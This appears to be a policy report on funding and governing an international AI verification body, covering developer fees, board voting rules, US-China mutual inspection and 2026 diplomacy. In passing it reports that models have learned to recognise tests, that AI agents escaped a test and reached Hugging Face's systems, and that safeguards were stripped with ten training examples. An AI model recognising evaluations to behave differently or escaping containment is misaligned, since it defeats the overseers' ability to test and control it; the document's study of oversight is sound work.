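That is less than four days of the four firms' planned capital spending for 2026. The nuclear industry never had customers investing on this scale, so an idea that looked unrealistic for the IAEA is at least affordable here. It is still unlikely, because governments would have to give up control over the budget and companies would have to pay for years of inspections in advance. The number of chips may also grow faster than the fund.

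### Making developers pay without letting them choose the inspector

Kalkar and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for charging developers. They argue that developers should pay for the checks because they profit from the systems and know the most about the risks. But they think that letting developers hire their own evaluators, as they do now, repeats a mistake from before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused to give the top rating. Some top-rated securities were full of risky mortgages.

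They propose a compulsory fund that companies pay into in advance. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators, assign the work and pay for it. It would first judge bids on competence and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right skills, but could not pick its own. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

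The closest model is the PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors. The law requires public companies and stockbrokers to pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Drug companies likewise pay fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. All four writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from a guaranteed fund, but the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors were paid centrally and assigned at random, is consistent with their argument.

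The American models would not transfer perfectly to AI. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB, so no single payer can do it much harm, but Belfield expects that rules for the largest training runs would apply to only five to ten companies. A developer that paid a quarter of an inspectorate's income would have influence even if it never chose an inspector, because everyone would know how much the inspectorate would lose if it refused to pay. Drug fees have a different weakness, because Congress renews them every five years after regulators have negotiated terms with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to ask for something in return.

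Fees are therefore safest when they cover a small part of the budget. Suppose developers pay the €25 million for safety tests and governments pay the other €244 million on the UN scale. If the United States withheld its dues, the body would lose €54 million. If it also stopped American developers from paying, the body would lose another €19 million, leaving about €196 million, or 73 percent of the budget. This split is nearly as secure as relying on dues alone, and it makes developers pay for the tests of their own products.

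A reserve of €73 million would cover both losses for a year. If two governments split the dues equally in the early period, the reserve would need to be about €141 million to replace US dues and the fees of US companies. Each founder could pay half of this before inspections began.

### The burden on small developers

A fixed charge falls hardest on small developers. If each test cost €500,000, a group with 16 H100s would pay as much to test one model as it paid for its chips. For a company that spends €1 billion on training a model, the same test would add 0.05 percent to that cost.

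Site fees have a similar problem. If sites paid for everything except the tests, the average fee would be €488,000 a year. Because a random check takes about the same time at every site, a fee based on cost would be nearly the same for small and large sites. The average fee comes to €49 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and €5 per chip at one with 100,000. Charging about €12 per chip instead would reduce the smaller site's bill to €121,000 and raise the larger site's to €1.2 million. The larger site would pay more than its inspections cost, but it could complete a forbidden training run much faster.

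Exempting small developers would be simpler. Belfield favours rules that apply only above a high level of training compute, where compliance would be a minor expense for companies. A body could also let universities and other non-commercial groups use its tests free of charge. Ten free tests a year would cost €5 million, less than 2 percent of the middle budget.

Such a threshold would exempt some people who create risks. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. No fee based on chips or training compute would apply to someone who did that. The developer that released the original model could pay more to reflect this danger, but inspectors would have to predict how other people might change the model. This is another reason to fund most of the work from general dues.

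### Taxation without a vote

A levy on chips would raise the cost of AI services everywhere, and companies could pass it on to customers in countries with no say over the rate. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, and €269 million a year divided among a billion users is only 27 cents each. But the lack of a say matters to governments that already feel excluded. Gomes warns of a verification system that poorer countries can use but not govern, and suggests that development banks or special funds pay for these countries' first monitored chips and for training their experts.

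Relying on donations from technology companies would raise a similar concern. The UN is considering a Global Fund on AI to help poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* warns that sponsors must not be able to buy political influence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's dependence on private investment could strengthen the companies whose power its own panel worries about. Both discuss development aid, where a donor may win customers. An inspectorate would have even more reason to refuse such donations, because it would be inspecting the donors.

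American companies could also complain about being taxed without a vote, since they would supply three quarters of a levy's revenue at a rate chosen partly by foreign governments. Congress would probably not let an international body tax them.

Dues avoid much of this difficulty because each legislature decides how to raise its own country's share. The United States could raise its €59 million by charging its AI companies, and the charge would equal 0.008 percent of the four firms' planned capital spending. Kenya could pay its much smaller share from general taxes. The inspectorate would not need to know how either government raised the money, and neither government could use weak chip sales as an excuse for missing a payment.

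## Choosing who governs AI verification

An AI verification body would mostly inspect companies in the United States and China, and both countries would expect a large say in running it. If votes were allocated by computing power, the United States could find China in violation on its own and block any such finding against itself. Giving each board member one vote avoids this, and letting inspectors' findings stand unless a large majority rejects them makes deadlock less likely. Neither country has offered to accept such an arrangement. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to admit inspectors. Verification is therefore more likely to begin with a small joint commission for mutual inspections than with a new agency.

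### The main proposals

Belfield would have an International AI Agency certify countries' regulation, and would deny advanced chips to countries without certification. The agency would have the same three jobs as the IAEA: writing standards, checking compliance and sharing the benefits of the technology. It would monitor companies and data centres, at first remotely and later through visits. He expects it to grow slowly out of the national institutes that test AI models. The IAEA's first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

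Belfield pairs this agency with a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together at a few secure sites. He thinks such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. Agreements with adversaries are the last of five phases. However, if the partners also dominated the agency's board, they would judge their own project and decide whether China could buy chips. Hatz reports a similar warning from researchers who studied why the Baruch Plan failed. They conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

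In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that supervision met a common standard. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from those countries. Trager and colleagues modelled the proposal on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses governments' controls on money laundering.

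Certifying countries requires fewer foreign inspectors and exposes fewer company secrets, but it relies on honest national regulators. It would also be hard to use against the United States, the largest AI power, because decertifying it would mean giving up a great many products. Deciding by consensus, as the task force does, is another weakness. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but its members did not agree over the next two years to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

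MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Because its monitoring starts at just over 16 H100 chips, inspectors would also visit universities and small firms in many countries. Wasil and colleagues mention related proposals in which governments would move certain kinds of advanced AI development into one joint international project focused on safety.

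| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would be inspected | Who could block a finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Agency | A board, if it copied the IAEA | Developers and large data centres | A minority of the board, depending on the voting rule |
| International AI Organization | Member governments | National regulators | Any member, if it decided by consensus |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The partnership's own sites | The partners |
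| Treaty to halt large training runs | A coalition led by the United States and China | Anyone with more than 16 H100s in one place | In practice, either leading power, by leaving |
| Mutual US-Chinese inspection | The two governments | Each other's data centres | Either government, though each could still accuse the other |

### Mutual inspection without a large secretariat

The American-Russian nuclear treaties show how two rivals can govern verification without an agency. The first START treaty set up a commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides. It usually met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Its proceedings were confidential, and every decision needed both governments' agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission resolved the disputes that arose under the treaty.

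The accused state could block any joint finding in such a commission, but the other side could still reach its own conclusion. The commission under New START last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty, partly by refusing to meet in the commission. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month.

The same arrangement for AI would leave most of the work to national agencies. The United States created such an agency in 1988 to train its inspectors and escort Soviet ones. The two countries would also have to agree on how many visits were fair. Suppose the world's 500 large data centres are divided like its computing power, with 375 in the United States and 75 in China. If each side could make 300 visits a year, American inspectors could visit every Chinese site four times, but Chinese inspectors could not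 visit every American site even once. They would need 1,500 visits a year to match that coverage. China would probably ask for more visits, and the United States would probably reply that equal numbers are the custom.

Mutual inspection would cover about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Other countries would learn only what the two governments chose to publish, which is a serious drawback for people who would suffer from an accident but have no inspectors of their own.

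### A sample board and vote

Suppose instead that a multilateral body has a 24-seat board. The eight countries that host the most AI computing power hold permanent seats, as the most advanced countries do at the IAEA. The other members elect the remaining 16 by region. Each board member has one vote.

In a hypothetical case, inspectors report that an American developer has carried out a forbidden training run. The United States and three allies vote against the finding, six members that rely on American chips or cloud services abstain, and the remaining 14 vote in favour. In a similar hypothetical case against China, three members vote against, five abstain and 16 vote in favour. The share of abstentions in these votes is within the range seen in the IAEA's votes on Iran.

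| Rule | Finding against the United States | Finding against China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes in proportion to computing power | Fails, with at most 25% in favour | Passes on American votes alone (75%) |
| One vote each, simple majority of those voting | Passes, 14 to 4 | Passes, 16 to 3 |
| One vote each, two thirds of those voting | Passes (12 needed) | Passes (13 needed) |
| One vote each, two thirds of all members | Fails (16 needed) | Passes (16 needed) |
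| Veto for the United States and China | Fails | Fails |
| Finding stands unless two thirds of all members reject it | Stands | Stands |

Proportional votes give the worst result, since one country would be judge in every case, including its own. But even with one vote each, a strict threshold protects the country with more friends. If *a* members vote against a finding, it survives up to this many abstentions:

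simple majority of those voting: 23 − 2*a*

two thirds of those voting: 24 − 3*a*

two thirds of all members: 8 − *a*

With four votes against, these limits are 15, 12 and 4. Under the strictest rule, the United States would need to persuade only five other members to abstain, which is much easier than persuading them to vote against the inspectors' findings.

The number of reserved seats also affects whether the countries holding them can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Blocking one takes nine votes on this board, so the eight countries with reserved seats cannot do it alone. On the IAEA's board it takes 12, so the 13 designated members could.

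Founders would also have to decide how to measure computing power. Gomes cites a count of cloud regions (areas where companies group their data centres) that offer the graphics chips used for AI. The United States and China host 49 of these regions, and all other countries together host 52. That gives the two about half the total, compared with 90 percent of supercomputer performance. The choice of measure would hardly affect their seats, but it could decide which countries get the other six. Crediting a data centre to the country where it stands, even if an American company owns it, would be sensible because that country has to let inspectors in.

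### Making findings hard to block

The last rule in the table puts the burden on those who want to reject a finding. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used an extreme version of this rule since 1995. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so a losing government cannot block a ruling by voting.

The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new judges, which required every member's consent. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear cases, so governments that lose can still file appeals that no one can hear. An AI verification body would need the same protection for appointments as for findings. One simple method is to keep the chief inspector in office until the board chooses a successor.

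Although such a body could easily accuse them, the United States and China might join if the treaty let each of them veto its penalties but not its findings. A finding without a penalty would still be useful because other members could treat it as grounds to suspend their own limits or stop sharing technology, and legislators in the accused country would learn something their government might have preferred to hide.

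### Whether companies should have a vote

AI companies know more about their systems than any government does, and they already set rules that affect other countries. For example, they decide who counts as a trusted user of their most dangerous tools and when to cut someone off, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes.

The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving companies votes. Each country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. This arrangement works partly because the employers' delegates represent millions of firms. But if an AI treaty's limits affected only five to ten companies, nearly every industry delegate would represent a company under inspection.

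A better model is the International Telecommunication Union, where companies join technical study groups but governments make the binding decisions. AI developers could advise on inspection methods in the same way. They could also read draft findings about themselves and have perhaps two weeks to propose corrections and mark trade secrets. The chief inspector would decide which corrections to accept.

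### What countries without frontier AI would receive

Inspectors would rarely visit most member countries, so those countries would have little to fear from joining. They might still want something in return for accepting limits on what they could build later. Belfield's agency would share the benefits of AI, and Hatz describes a similar proposal called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under that proposal, members would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

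A French commission recommended more specific benefits in 2024, including a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. If that meant giving them 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, the cost at the price of an H100 would be:

202,000 chips × €31,250 = €6.3 billion

Spread over five years, that is nearly five times the middle estimate for verification. A smaller bargain could copy the IAEA, which plans to spend about €0.75 on technical cooperation for each euro of verification. With a verification budget of €269 million, this ratio would provide about €203 million a year, enough for some 6,500 chips if it were all spent on them. After five years, recipients would have chips equal to about 0.16 percent of the world's present stock. That could support research in dozens of universities, but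 it would not let a country train a leading model.

Sharing hardware carries some risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. A verification body could instead offer free computing time at data centres it already monitors, and stop the service if someone misused it. Regional centres jointly owned by several countries would be safer for governments that fear being cut off.

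Some of these countries can now get help without accepting inspections. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 38 have now signed, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. The organisation will help members exchange technology, run joint research and use AI in industry and medicine. China holds the treaty's official documents. To attract members, a verification body would have to offer more than this or persuade China to make its help conditional on accepting inspections.

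### Protecting secrets

An inspectorate that kept copies of leading models would be a tempting target for thieves. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels, the third of which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. He found that no AI company had reached that level in 2024. A new international body might not do better, so inspectors should examine models and records at the company's site and take away only their results.

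Some checks reveal very little. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded requests to chips at random. A late reply suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing about the work.

The board is a harder problem because its members include the inspected companies' rivals. Board members could receive the inspectors' conclusions and a summary of the evidence, while a preselected panel of experts from several countries checked the details. This would protect secrets but require governments to trust a few people in a serious dispute. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept more openness if they see the risks as greater. The founders could therefore start with strict secrecy and agree on a date to review it.

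### Keeping the rules current

The chemical weapons treaty has a relatively quick procedure for changing its technical lists, but its members still took 27 months to respond to a new threat. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Members agreed to add the Novichok agents to the treaty's list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

For AI that would be very slow. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for 27 months:

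improvement = 2^(27/8) = about 10

A developer could then use a tenth of the computing power to train a model about as capable as those the old limit was meant to prevent.

It isn't obvious that the limit should fall, though. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest projects. Rising thresholds make sense if the purpose is to pay special attention to the newest and least understood models, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger needs a falling limit. Governments would have to decide which purpose they want the limit to serve before choosing a procedure for changing it.

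Changes to the rules for AI verification should not require every member's consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using this to block updates to the control lists. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a better rule. If members cannot agree on tighter limits for a chemical the treaty already controls, a two-thirds vote can impose them on everyone, provided it includes a majority of the richer countries voting and a majority of the developing countries voting. The limits take effect about six months later, without countries having to ratify them.

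On the sample board, a similar rule would require 16 votes, including at least five from the eight reserved seats and nine from the 16 elected ones. The United States and China could block a change only if two other major AI countries or any seven other members joined them.

### Critics of the nuclear model

Politicians still find the nuclear comparison attractive. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Many specialists are less convinced. Belfield sorts their objections to an IAEA for AI into three groups and answers each.

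Some critics say that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce the missing evidence. This reply is less convincing now that models have learned to recognise tests. Accidents may be changing more minds than tests are. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

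Others object that software is intangible and spreads easily. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely for this reason. Belfield answers that training takes place in enormous buildings that use a great deal of power. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. He concedes that his proposals would be much weaker if developers found ways to train with less computing or across scattered sites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed could rival the leading ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. This shows why inspectors could not rely on size alone, though it doesn't refute Belfield. His answer also doesn't help once someone has copied a finished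 model.

The third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful and points out that 178 countries belonged to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, since many countries joined for technical help. The record on Iran is mixed, because inspectors found undeclared material but governments took months or years to act on it. A similar delay would matter more for AI, where someone could break the rules in days and copy the result.

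Two other doubts are harder to answer. Hatz cites researchers who think the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no comparable shared understanding about AI yet. Rost argues that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that this becomes less true as AI systems improve. In an extreme case, a board of diplomats would vote on evidence that its own experts could not fully interpret.

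Some lawyers are more optimistic, including Martin and Kelly (2026), who argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their claim is easier to defend for rules about conduct, such as requiring companies to declare training runs, than for a promise that a model is safe, so a treaty should probably begin with those rules.

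### Where governments stand

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise another exchange no later than November.

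The incident channel is the more practical of the two. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably hire technical staff. An inspectorate would need much the same things, so the channel could be useful preparation for one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

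In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions may make it harder to persuade China that cooperation will bring it better access to technology.

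Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement has no means of verification, and it would be among the hardest to verify because inspectors would need to see how armed forces make decisions. The two governments still had to work out the details of the incident channel.

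Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it. That appears to rule out an international agency with American participation for now, though perhaps not a bilateral deal. September's voluntary White House accord with six technology companies does not bind any government. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

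On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027, but neither has the power to create an inspectorate.

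Several European governments would go further. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said that the European Union should initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. European countries could set up a verification body among themselves and invite others to join, but its inspectors could not enter the most important data centres until the United States or China joined.
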